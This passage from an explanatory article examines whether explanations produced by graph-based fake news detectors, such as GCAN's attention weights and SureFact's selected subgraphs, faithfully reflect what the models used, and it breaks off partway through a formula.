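# Explainable graph models for fake news detection, and whether their explanations are faithful

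## How a graph model detects fake news, and what it means to explain one

Fake news detection uses a computer to decide whether a news story or social media post is fake or real. Some detectors use only the text. A graph-based detector also uses which accounts shared the story, who replied to whom, and what they wrote. It represents all this as a graph, or network, and classifies the whole graph, usually with a graph neural network (GNN), a neural network that takes graphs as input.

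Graph models are used to detect fake news because rumours have been observed to spread differently from ordinary news. Ma, Gao and Wong (2017), in *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning*, write that an obscure account typically starts a rumour and more popular accounts then spread it, whereas ordinary news tends to start with a popular account and spread directly through many ordinary users. *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation* (2026) starts from the same difference, and criticises earlier detectors mainly for capturing it with ad hoc features. Graph-based detectors can be highly accurate. A survey by Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2023), *Fake News Detection through Graph-based Neural Networks*, lists 96% accuracy for one well-known detector on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo.

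A label of "fake" alone is not much use to a moderator, a journalist, or someone whose post a platform has just removed. Researchers have therefore built detectors that point to particular replies, users or words as the grounds for a verdict, and separate tools that do the same for other detectors. This output is usually called an explanation, but it is surprisingly hard to establish whether it gives the grounds the model used.

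### From a story to a graph

Ma and colleagues define a propagation tree as $T(r) = \langle V, E \rangle$, where $r$ is the source post and the root of the tree, and $V$ is the set of posts in the thread. An edge in $E$ from $v_i$ to $v_j$ means that $v_j$ directly answers or retweets $v_i$. Each node carries the text of the post, the time since the source post, and some attributes of the user (follower count, verification status, number of past posts). Their classifier compared whole trees with one another and used no neural network. GNN detectors kept the tree but replaced this comparison with a graph neural network.

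*Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (Bian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bi-GCN, one of the most widely extended of these models. Bi-GCN represents each post by the TF-IDF weights of words from a 5,000-word vocabulary. These weights count a word for less if it appears in many posts, and they don't record word order. An explanation that quotes a reply in full therefore shows the reader more information than the model received.

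*User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* (Dou, Shu and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework called UPFD, which builds the graph from people instead of posts. The root is the news story, and every other node is an account that retweeted it. To compute an account's features, the system uses a pretrained language model to turn the account's last 200 tweets into lists of numbers, then averages them. A variant uses profile attributes instead.

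UPFD estimates the edges in its graphs and fills in some missing user data. If an account follows any of the earlier sharers, its edge comes from whichever of them shared most recently; if it follows none, the edge comes from the account with the most followers. Where an account had been suspended or deleted, Dou and colleagues substituted random tweets from other users who had shared the same story. An explanation that highlights an edge may therefore be highlighting a guess, and one that highlights a suspended account may rest on somebody else's tweets. Such an explanation can still be accurate about the model, which did receive those inputs, but it is a poor guide to what real people did.

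### From a graph to a verdict

A GNN works in rounds. In each round, every node collects the numbers of its neighbours and combines them with its own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write round $k$ for a node $v$ with neighbours $\mathcal{N}(v)$ as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big)\Big).$$

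AGGREGATE may be a sum, an average or a maximum. The whole step, called message passing, normally contains weights that training adjusts. After $k$ rounds, a node's numbers reflect everything up to $k$ edges away. A pooling step, often a sum or mean over all nodes, then reduces the graph to a single vector, which an ordinary classifier turns into a label.

In a toy example, source post S has three replies, A, B and C, each connected by an edge only to S. Every post has one feature. The model runs one round, in which it adds the features of each post's neighbours to the post's own. This is the update in Xu and colleagues' Graph Isomorphism Network, without its learned parts. The model then takes the mean over the posts and classifies the story as fake if the mean is above 1. *GraphNNK* (2026) describes the same method of summing over neighbours and then pooling.

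| Node | Own feature | Neighbours | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | A, B, C | 1 + 4 + 0 − 1 = 4 |
| A | 4 | S | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| B | 0 | S | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C | −1 | S | −1 + 1 = 0 |

The total is 10, the mean is 2.5, and the verdict is "fake".

This model is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much each post contributes to the total. The feature of S is counted four times, once at S and once at each reply. Each reply's feature is counted twice, once at the reply itself and once at S. Reply A therefore contributes the most, 2 × 4 = 8, while S contributes 4 × 1 = 4, B contributes 0, and C contributes −2.

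CAM, a method that Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, is another reasonable way to score the nodes. It multiplies the value each node holds just before pooling by the classifier's weights, which gives S, A, B and C scores of 4, 5, 1 and 0. These also add up to 10, but S now looks nearly as important as A, and B gets credit although its own feature was zero, because the 1 it holds came from S. Both sets of scores are correct for the same model, but CAM credits the nodes that hold the values at pooling, while the earlier scores trace those values back to the input. "Reply B mattered a little" could therefore refer to either B's value at pooling or its original feature. This ambiguity comes with every GNN because message passing mixes information between nodes.

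Real detectors don't allow such clean bookkeeping anyway. A layer of Bi-GCN computes

$$H_k = \sigma(\hat{A} H_{k-1} W_{k-1}),$$

where $H$ holds the features of all nodes, $\hat{A}$ encodes the edges (including one from each node to itself), $W$ holds learned weights, and $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. Because of $\sigma$, the effect of one reply depends on what the others contribute, and no fixed list of shares adds up to the verdict. Bi-GCN runs two such layers down the tree, from posts to their replies, and two more up the tree. After each layer it also attaches the source post's features from the layer before to every node. It then averages over nodes, joins the two averages and outputs a probability for each label. The attachment step means that the source post's words are present at every reply, so a high score for a reply node may owe a good deal to the source.

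The choice of AGGREGATE also limits which explanations can be true. Xu and colleagues showed that a sum can preserve the full collection of neighbours, while an average keeps only the proportions and a maximum ignores repeats. For example, the average of ten identical sceptical replies is the same as the average of one. If a model only averages, "many people doubted it" is therefore a plausible but false explanation of its verdict.

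### The datasets and their labels

Research on graph-based detection relies on a few datasets. Ma and colleagues built Twitter15 and Twitter16. PHEME comes from *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter, 2016) and covered five news events. Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) released an extended version with nine events in *All-in-one*. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) assembled *FakeNewsNet*, which covers political news in PolitiFact and celebrity news in GossipCop. Dou and colleagues reduced both parts to balanced sets for UPFD. The Weibo counts below come from *Jointly embedding the local and global relations of heterogeneous graph* (2019).

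| Dataset | Stories or source posts | Labels | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 1,490 | 374 non-rumour, 370 false, 372 true, 374 unverified | Debunking websites, adjusted for the post's stance |
| Twitter16 | 818 | 205 non-rumour, 205 false, 205 true, 203 unverified | As Twitter15 |
| Weibo | 4,664 | 2,313 false rumours, 2,351 non-rumours | The platform's community management centre |
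| PHEME, five events | 5,802 | 1,972 rumours, 3,830 non-rumours | Journalists |
| PHEME, nine events | 6,425 | 2,402 rumours (1,067 true, 638 false, 697 unverified), 4,023 non-rumours | Journalists |
| PolitiFact (UPFD) | 314 | 157 fake, 157 real | Fact-checkers' verdicts |
| GossipCop (UPFD) | 5,464 | 2,732 fake, 2,732 real | Fact-checkers' scores for fakes; publisher for real stories |

The labels do not all mean the same thing. Zubiaga and colleagues use "rumour" for a circulating story that nobody has yet confirmed, and they object to studies that treat it as a synonym for a false one. Kochkina and colleagues' counts for PHEME's five original events add up to 1,972 rumours, of which only 393 turned out false and 1,008 turned out true. The survey by Gong and colleagues notes the difference but still lists all 1,972 under "number of fake news". A detector that separates PHEME's rumours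 from its non-rumours has learned to spot unconfirmed reports, so an explanation of its verdict is about whether a report is unconfirmed, not whether it is false.

For Twitter15 and Twitter16, Ma and colleagues took the verdict on each event from debunking sites, then flipped it for any source post that denied the claim. A tweet that says a false rumour is false therefore carries the label "true". This labelling is sensible, but it makes the language of denial in the source post a useful cue for one of the four classes.

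GossipCop worries me more than any of these would be the natural reaction of someone about to explain a model trained on it.

Nearly 90% of the stories on the GossipCop site scored below 5 out of 10, the cut-off for "fake", so Shu and colleagues had too few real ones. They added articles from the entertainment site E! Online and counted them all as real. Because the fake and real stories came from different sources, a model can score well by recognising E! Online's style or audience.

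Graph sizes also vary between papers. Ma and colleagues report an average of 223 posts per tree for Twitter15, while *Rumor Detection on Twitter with Claim-Guided Hierarchical Graph Attention Networks* (2021) reports 52. Retweets, which make up 89% of Twitter15, are one reason such figures differ. *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020), for example, drops them on the assumption that they add no new information. An explanation that keeps 10% of the graph can therefore contain about 22 posts in one paper and five in another.

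### Three questions inside "why is this fake?"

One PHEME event is a rumour that the footballer Michael Essien had caught Ebola. Someone who asks why a detector marked it as fake could want any of three things.

The story is false because Essien did not have Ebola, which journalists established by checking. Replies in the thread may repeat this finding, but a detector of the kind above cannot verify them.

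Across many stories, sceptical replies are a sign of falsehood, whether or not a particular detector uses them. *Classifying Tweet Level Judgements of Rumours in Social Media* (2015) cites an earlier finding that Twitter users affirmed true rumours more than 90% of the time and challenged false ones about half the time.

The model may have used the sceptical replies, or just the name. All 14 Essien threads in PHEME are false rumours, so a detector trained on some of them could get the rest right from the word "Essien" and ignore the replies. Kochkina and colleagues rule this out by testing on events that were not in the training data. A random split would not rule it out, because Essien threads could end up in both the training and test sets.

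Faithfulness concerns only the question of what this model used. A reader may care more about the other two questions, but a good answer to either can be a false account of the model. Gong and colleagues describe how the field tends to confuse these questions. They say explainability in fake news detection is supposed to show why an article might be misinformation, but existing work mostly describes a model's internal workings.

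An explanation meant to describe the model can easily end up describing the data instead, without anyone noticing. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides a prediction among the input features. Using health survey records of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. A version of Shapley values that breaks the correlations between features correctly gave body mass index no credit. A version that preserves those correlations gave it some, because it is correlated with waist size and the other features, even though it was never an input to the model.

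Chen and colleagues defend both kinds of explanation, each for different uses. A bank that must tell an applicant why its model refused a loan needs an explanation that is true to the model. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to learn about nature, and an explanation that is true to the data can be more useful. The distinction still applies to recent work such as *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates feature importance without any access to the model. According to the paper, its explanations are therefore necessarily true to the data. In fake news detection, a method that respects correlations could credit sceptical replies even when the detector uses only the source post.

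### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes such an explanation for the model's reasoning. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

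People therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to say which words it relied on, they would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with the evidence a human expert would cite does not help either, since a model may be right for odd reasons, and its mistakes need faithful explanations as much as its successes do. If a detector rejects a true story about Essien because of his name, the faithful explanation highlights the name, even though that looks like a foolish reason to reject the story.

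An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust verdicts that come with highlighted punctuation, and their accuracy would rise, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

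We therefore have to test the model itself, which is done mainly in two ways. An explanation is *necessary* to the extent that removing it from the input changes the prediction, and *sufficient* to the extent that the prediction stays the same when we keep only the explanation. Work on GNNs usually scores these as Fid+ and Fid−, respectively. In the toy example, reply A does well on both as an explanation. Deleting A lowers the mean from 2.5 to one third, which flips the verdict to "real". Keeping only A gives a mean of 4, so the verdict is still "fake".

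Even here, "remove" is ambiguous. If we leave A in place and set its feature to zero, the mean falls to 0.5 instead of one third, because the graph still has four nodes and A still picks up the feature of S. The difference is harmless in this case, but it shows that the result of a deletion test depends on how something is deleted as well as how important it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which still uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, makes a related point. It calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can only measure it through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

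Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so someone can always find an input on which it misleads. They would rather know how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

Explanations of GNNs come from two kinds of system. A post hoc explainer scores the parts of a trained detector's input, for example by changing them and recording the output. CAM, another post hoc method, multiplies the classifier's weights by the numbers each node holds just before pooling. A self-explaining model produces an explanation as part of its prediction. As Kakkad and colleagues describe it, one module $g$ selects a subgraph of the full graph $G$ to serve as the explanation, and a second module $f$ predicts the label from that subgraph alone. Training adjusts both modules so that $f(g(G))$ matches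 the correct label.

In the built-in design, $f$ never receives the discarded posts, so they cannot influence it directly. They can still influence it indirectly, because $g$ receives the whole graph before selecting posts, and its selection can convey a verdict based on the posts it discarded. The design therefore doesn't guarantee faithfulness, though many people assume it does. Jacovi and Goldberg call "inherent interpretability" a claim that needs the same tests as any other.

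## Authors' illustrations: attention weights shown as explanations

Many of the detectors that their authors call explainable rely on attention, which gives each word, post or user a positive weight and passes on the weighted average. The weights add up to one and are easy to show as a heat map, in which the darkest cells are presented as the reasons for the verdict. In papers on fake news, the evidence that these weights are faithful is often just a few pictures that the authors picked, though the weights look faithful because they come from inside the model.

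Lu and Li (2020) built GCAN (Graph-aware Co-Attention Networks), a detector that later ones imitate. It labels a tweet true or fake using the tweet's text and the list of accounts that retweeted it, but no replies. Lu and Li also wanted it to highlight a few words and a few retweeters as evidence for the label.

### How GCAN reaches a verdict

GCAN describes each retweeter with ten numbers and receives none of the text that retweeters wrote. Eight of the numbers describe the account: the word counts of its self-description and screen name, its counts of followers, accounts followed and stories posted, the time since its first story, whether it is verified, and whether it allows location tagging. The other two are the delay between the source tweet and the retweet, and the length of the retweet path back to the source.

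A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of neural network, processes the source tweet one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It represents each word as a vector $s^i$ that also contains some information about the words before it.

GCAN keeps only the first 40 retweeters of each story, although the average story has 292 retweets in Lu and Li's version of Twitter15 and 309 in their version of Twitter16. If a story has fewer than 40 retweeters, GCAN repeats some of them to fill the list. Another GRU processes the users in order, and GCAN averages its outputs into one vector $h$. A convolutional network also slides along the same list and encodes each run of three consecutive users, which gives 38 vectors $c^j$.

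The graph comes in next. Lu and Li did not know which of the retweeters had interacted, so they connected every user to every other, which makes 780 edges for 40 users. Each edge has a weight equal to the cosine similarity of the two users' feature vectors:

$$\omega_{\alpha\beta} = \frac{x_\alpha \cdot x_\beta}{\lVert x_\alpha \rVert\, \lVert x_\beta \rVert}.$$

An edge in GCAN therefore does not represent an observed retweet, and an edge with a large weight may join two strangers with similar profiles. The model computes every edge from the ten features, so the graph contains no information beyond them. Two rounds of message passing over this graph give each user a new vector $g^j$.

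Co-attention then weighs words and users against each other. With the word vectors as the columns of $S$ and the user vectors as the columns of $G$, GCAN computes a proximity matrix

$$F = \tanh(S^\top W_{sg}\, G),$$

whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ scores how well word $i$ matches user $j$. The matrix carries information about the users over to the words:

$$H^s = \tanh\big(W_s S + (W_g G) F^\top\big), \qquad a^s = \text{softmax}(w_{hs}^\top H^s).$$

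Softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so $a^s$ holds one attention weight per word. A corresponding formula gives the user weights $a^g$. The model then computes the weighted averages $\hat{s}_1 = \sum_i a^s_i s^i$ and $\hat{g} = \sum_j a^g_j g^j$.

GCAN repeats the procedure with the 38 vectors $c^j$ in place of the graph vectors, hence the name "dual co-attention". This gives $\hat{s}_2$ and $\hat{c}$. The classifier takes all four averages and $h$ as input.

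### What the displayed weights leave out

Lu and Li take their explanations only from the second co-attention, the one over the retweet sequence. They leave out the graph-based co-attention because, they write, features learned from the constructed graph are not intuitively interpretable. That reason concerns plausibility, but the classifier still uses the graph-based averages, and the explanation covers only two of the classifier's five inputs.

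One of the other three, $h$, averages over all the retweeters without using attention, so a user with a displayed weight near zero can still influence the prediction.

Each displayed user weight applies to a vector that merges three consecutive retweeters, so any of the three could be the reason a cell is dark. The word weights have a similar problem because the GRU carries information from earlier words forward.

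Even a complete set of weights would not show how much each input contributed, because a contribution depends on the vector as well as its weight. Suppose a simple model gives three users weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that at full weight their vectors would change the score for "fake" by 0.1, 1 and −4. Their contributions are 0.06, 0.3 and −0.4. A heat map of the weights would make the first user look most important, although that user affects the score least. The third user, who has the lowest weight, affects it most, by lowering the score for "fake".

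### Accuracy and illustrations

Lu and Li tested GCAN on the tweets labelled true or fake in Twitter15 and Twitter16. They trained on a random 70% of these tweets, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

| | Twitter15 | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|
| Source tweets | 742 | 412 |
| Accuracy of GCAN | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Accuracy without the graph part | 0.864 | 0.794 |
| Best competing accuracy | 0.738 | 0.758 |

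These were strong results for 2020, and they are best read as history. The gain from the graph part amounts to about three test tweets on Twitter15 and 14 on Twitter16. Whatever caused it, it wasn't knowledge of who retweeted whom, since the edges hold none. (Shuffling the edges of a real propagation graph is a better way to find out whether a detector needs its structure.)

The accuracy for Twitter16 also seems inconsistent with the precision of 0.759 and recall of 0.763 that Lu and Li report beside it. On a set with almost equal numbers of true and fake tweets, those two figures imply an accuracy of about 0.76.

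The explanations have much less support. Lu and Li show word clouds for two test tweets that they selected. One is a fake report of a possible Ebola patient in strict isolation in Kansas City, and the largest words in its cloud include "breaking" and "strict". The other is a true tweet about Michael Brown, whom a police officer shot in Ferguson, and "confirmed" and "irrelevant" stand out in its cloud. They say this fits common knowledge, since fake news tends to use dramatic words and real news tends to use words of confirmation.

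The fit is evidence that the explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful. In the Ebola tweet, "strict" comes after "ebola", so its vector may include information from that word. The word cloud could look the same if the detector had learned that Ebola stories in its training data were usually false.

Lu and Li also plot the user weights for three fake and three true stories, picked at random. They conclude that one should look first at the accounts that retweet early, and add that the evidence in fake stories may be spread evenly along the sequence. Six stories are too few to establish either pattern, and the plots cover only the first 40 retweeters.

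The last illustration is a single case of "suspicious" users. The highlighted accounts are unverified and fairly new, have short self-descriptions, and are close to the source on the retweet path. Lu and Li describe these users as attending most to the words "breaking" and "pipeline". They do not report how many accounts with the same traits retweeted true stories.

GCAN's paper contains no deletion test of these explanations. In its ablation study, accuracy falls each time a whole component, such as co-attention or the graph part, is removed. This shows that the components help across many tweets, but not whether "breaking" and "strict" drove the verdict on the Ebola tweet. Lu and Li also did not test the explanations on readers. SureFact's developers later ran such a test for their detector, which predicts from a selected subgraph.

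### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers working on text had already argued about this a year before GCAN. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference, mainly with bidirectional recurrent networks.

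Jain and Wallace first compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when a word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On the classification tasks, the average correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47. In simpler models that encode each word separately, it was between 0.65 and 0.81. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the low correlation, because its vector for one word may hold information from all the others, while the heat map assigns the weight to that word alone.

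For the second, they kept the trained model and the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. They then searched, for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. The difference they found was often close to the maximum possible. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the substitute weights emphasized "was", but the prediction was the same.

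One exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital notes. Changing its attention weights on positive cases did change the output, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the substitute weights. A trained model computes its attention with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text without using those parameters, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

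Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. One replaces the learned attention with equal weights and retrains the model. If performance hardly falls, the task does not need attention, and the attention weights are no use as an explanation. On two sets of news texts, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped both sets from the later tests. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

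Another experiment trains the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the substitute weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

In the remaining two tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained a whole adversarial model to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. They then gave different sets of attention weights to a much simpler model that processes each word in isolation, and measured how well it classified. If the adversarial model's weights described the words as well as the original's did, the simpler model should have classified equally well with either set.

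| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The figures are F1 scores. The original attention weights improved the simple model's score on all four tasks, so they contained real information about which words matter. The adversary's weights performed much worse on three of the tasks.

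This doesn't settle whether the original weights are faithful, because they could be faithful to the data but not to the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found adversarial models that matched the original's performance with clearly different attention weights, which they write should give pause to anyone who wants one faithful interpretation. The two papers are therefore closer on faithfulness than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention more firmly as a source of plausible explanations.

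Neither paper tested GCAN or a closely similar model. Jain and Wallace left out models in which two inputs attend to each other, as they do in co-attention. But GCAN does have a recurrent encoder beneath the attention, which they suspected of causing the problem. GCAN's ablation study resembles the equal-weights test and suggests that co-attention improves the model's performance, which is a precondition for using the weights as an explanation. No one has run the more demanding tests, even though Lu and Li released their code.

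The argument has continued since. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to repair attention-based explanations, including one that accounts for the size of the vectors as well as their weights. It also cites two other researchers who asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both original positions rest mainly on experiments.

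Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are mistaken. They isolate a part of the weights, "efficient attention", that they say has a causal role in the output of transformers. Their evidence comes from language tasks that depend on context, and it supports this processed form of attention, which differs from the raw weights in GCAN's word clouds.

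### Attention on the edges of a graph

During message passing in a graph attention network, each node assigns attention weights to its neighbours, and usually to itself, before combining their vectors. *MVAN* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2025) applies such a network to retweeters and a separate attention mechanism to the words of the source tweet. Ni and colleagues write that the two mechanisms can find suspicious users and key clue words.

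Edge weights are hard to compare across nodes because softmax makes them add up to one around each node separately. If a user has one neighbour, the weights cover two nodes, the neighbour and the user, so a weight of 0.5 shows no preference. If a user has 300 neighbours, the weights cover 301 nodes, and a weight of 0.01 is about three times the even share.

Several layers make this worse. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, criticise the common practice of averaging an edge's weights over the layers. Their method, GAtt, follows every route by which information crosses an edge and reaches the node whose prediction needs explaining. It multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the routes. For an edge from $i$ to $j$ and a target node $v$ in a network of $L$ layers, the score is

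$$\phi^v_{i,j} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A(L)\cdots A(m+1)\big]_{v,j}\,\big[A(m)\big]_{j,i},$$

where $A(m)$ holds the attention weights of layer $m$, and the product in the first bracket is the identity matrix when $m = L$.

Shin and colleagues give a two-layer example in which node 40 sends information to the target, node 27. The edge's second-layer weight, 0.25, counts in full. Its first-layer weight, 0.9, is multiplied by 0.25 because the information must then pass through node 27's connection to itself, which has that weight. The edge's score is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475.

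Averaging would give this edge 0.575. An edge one step further out, leading into node 40, might have a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Averaging would give that edge 0.9 and rank it higher. But only its first-layer message can reach node 27 by the second layer, where it is multiplied by a weight of 0.25, so GAtt would give the edge 0.225 and rank it lower.

Shin and colleagues measured faithfulness on seven real-world datasets and found that GAtt was much more faithful than averaging the attention weights. They conclude that graph attention networks are highly explainable once the weights are adjusted this way. That seems too strong to me, because the formula uses only attention weights, and an edge with a high score may still carry a vector that hardly affects the prediction. GAtt also cannot make GCAN's graph a faithful explanation, because the graph's edge weights are profile similarities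 that the model never learned.

### Detectors since GCAN

*GRACE* (Mamyrbayev, Turysbek and colleagues, 2025) has nearly the same design as GCAN, which came out five years earlier. It uses a fully connected graph of retweeters, with cosine similarities on the edges, and dual co-attention between tweet and users. In its illustration, the suspicious users have the same traits as in GCAN's example, and the highlighted words are again "breaking" and "pipeline". The paper calls its explanations meaningful and coherent but reports no test of faithfulness. It does acknowledge that a fully connected graph may misrepresent real interactions.

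Even GRACE's accuracy is uncertain. The paper's text gives 92.50% on Twitter16, but its results and ablation tables both give 79.11%. The results table lists GCAN, the model GRACE extends, at 90.84%, so GRACE is either slightly more accurate than GCAN or much less accurate.

*Propagation Structure-Aware Graph Transformer for Robust and Interpretable Fake News Detection* (2024) takes a more promising approach. It criticizes earlier detectors for treating every user in a propagation graph as relevant. Its model learns to weaken or remove the attention links between users who don't help with the task. A removed link is easier to interpret than a small weight because no information passes along it in that layer. But the information may still arrive by another route, and the choice of links itself depends on the users. The abstract reports that experiments demonstrate interpretability but doesn't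 name a measure of faithfulness.

Martirano and Comito, in *Unveiling Misinformation Spread with Graph Neural Networks*, use a graph attention network, but their explanations come from user rankings rather than attention weights. They rank users with a gradient-based version of GNNExplainer, a post hoc explainer, and with centrality measures, which describe how well connected a user is. On two datasets, MuMiN and PolitiFact, most of the top 100 users in every ranking were spreaders of fake news, which Martirano and Comito treat as support for their approach.

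This evidence is weak support for faithfulness. Centrality describes the network and would be the same whatever the detector had learned. One of Martirano and Comito's two explainer scores also adds up the contributions of all the edges at a user, so people with many connections tend to score higher. On MuMiN, the reported recall for each class and the overall score imply that about nine in ten of the tested claims were false, so a ranking of users there could easily contain mostly spreaders of fake news for that reason alone. PolitiFact is more balanced, which makes the result there more interesting, but they did not delete the top-ranked users to see whether the detector's verdicts changed.

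### Calling real people suspicious

Wrongly highlighting a user can do more harm than wrongly highlighting a word, because users are people and these papers suggest uses for the lists of highlighted users. Lu and Li mention platforms and government agencies that want to inspect suspicious users. Mamyrbayev and colleagues suggest identifying high-risk accounts early. Martirano and Comito write that in networks like PolitiFact, targeting key individuals may be adequate.

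None of the evidence above justifies that. In GCAN, a high weight may belong to the next account in the list, or may have counted towards a prediction of "real". Many new, unverified accounts with short descriptions belong to ordinary newcomers. Martirano and Comito label users by the stories they discuss and spread, and their rule includes no condition for whether a user endorsed a false story or argued against it.

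Sharing a false story is not good evidence of bad intent. Rath, Morales and Srivastava (2021), in *SCARLET*, built an attention model that predicts who will spread false information, with an accuracy of 87.6% on networks spreading false stories. Its explanation also rests on one figure, which compares the neighbours of people who spread a false story with those of people who spread its refutation. But the data, which cover eight news events, also include 278 people who shared both, 212 of them from a single event. Most shared the false story first and the refutation later, typically after about a day. Rath and colleagues infer that these people trusted whoever passed the story on and then corrected themselves. GCAN's ten features would not distinguish them from someone who shared the same story to deceive.

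## Tests with readers: detectors that predict from a selected subgraph

Self-explaining models predict from a selected subgraph and discard the rest of the graph, whereas an attention map gives some weight to every word and user. The survey *Graph Learning* (2025) describes a common training goal for these models, which is to select a subgraph that shares as much information as possible with the prediction and as little as possible with the full graph.

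The main example in fake news detection is SureFact. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Reinforcement Subgraph Reasoning for Fake News Detection* and tested its explanations on readers.

### FinerFact, the predecessor

Several of the same researchers had published another detector, FinerFact, earlier that year in *Towards Fine-Grained Reasoning for Fake News Detection* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022). FinerFact ranks posts, users and keywords with a fixed formula. Users start with a high score if they have many followers, appear on many lists and follow few accounts, and posts do if they have many retweets. The scores then spread along the edges of a graph, much as in Google's PageRank, so an important user's posts also become important.

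FinerFact uses a topic model to sort the material into topics. For each topic, it keeps a few sentences from the article and a sample of posts and users, favouring those with high scores. It then gives each topic a probability of "fake" and a weight, and the verdict is the weighted sum of these probabilities.

Jin and colleagues support the explanations with a single case, a false story that the FBI lawyer Lisa Page had disclosed orders to cover up Chinese hacking of a Democratic Party server. Two of the four topics shown pointed to "fake", and they had larger weights than the other two. In one of these two topics, a user doubted that a lawyer would have known about the hack.

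FinerFact runs message passing over the full graph before it uses the selected accounts, so accounts that aren't on its list of users can still affect the verdict.

### How SureFact selects its subgraphs

SureFact's graph has four kinds of node:

- Claims come from the article. One node, $d$, holds the whole text, and others hold the title and the individual sentences.
- Posts are the tweets, retweets and replies about the story.
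- Users have profile features, such as follower counts, and behavioural ones, such as how often they have joined discussions of fake news. (If that count includes the story under test, it gives away the label.)
- Keywords come from a topic model.

Edges record who wrote each post, who replied to or retweeted whom, which posts resemble which claims, and where each keyword appears.

Yang and colleagues split the prediction into two parts:

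$$P(y \mid G) \approx \sum_{g_{1\sim M}} P(y \mid g_{1\sim M})\; P(g_{1\sim M} \mid G).$$

Here $g_{1\sim M}$ is a set of $M$ subgraphs. The selector gives $P(g_{1\sim M} \mid G)$, the probability of choosing that set from the full graph $G$, and the classifier gives $P(y \mid g_{1\sim M})$, the probability of label $y$ given the set. The formula is approximate because the exact rule uses $P(y \mid g_{1\sim M}, G)$ instead of the classifier's term. Leaving out $G$ assumes that the rest of the graph adds no information about the label once the subgraphs are known.

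Selection starts at $d$ and takes three rounds. The selector first picks eight claims or tweets as seeds, then adds up to four neighbours of each seed, and finally adds up to two neighbours of each of those. Each seed and the nodes added from it form a connected subgraph, and no node belongs to more than one subgraph. Yang and colleagues put the limit at 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 nodes, but that seems to count only the last round. Including the earlier rounds would give 8 + 32 + 64 = 104.

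In each round, the selector scores every candidate node $v$ with a small neural network:

$$\pi'_\theta(v, s_t) = \text{softmax}_v\big(W_0\, \text{ReLU}(W_1 (o_v \oplus z_v \oplus s_t))\big).$$

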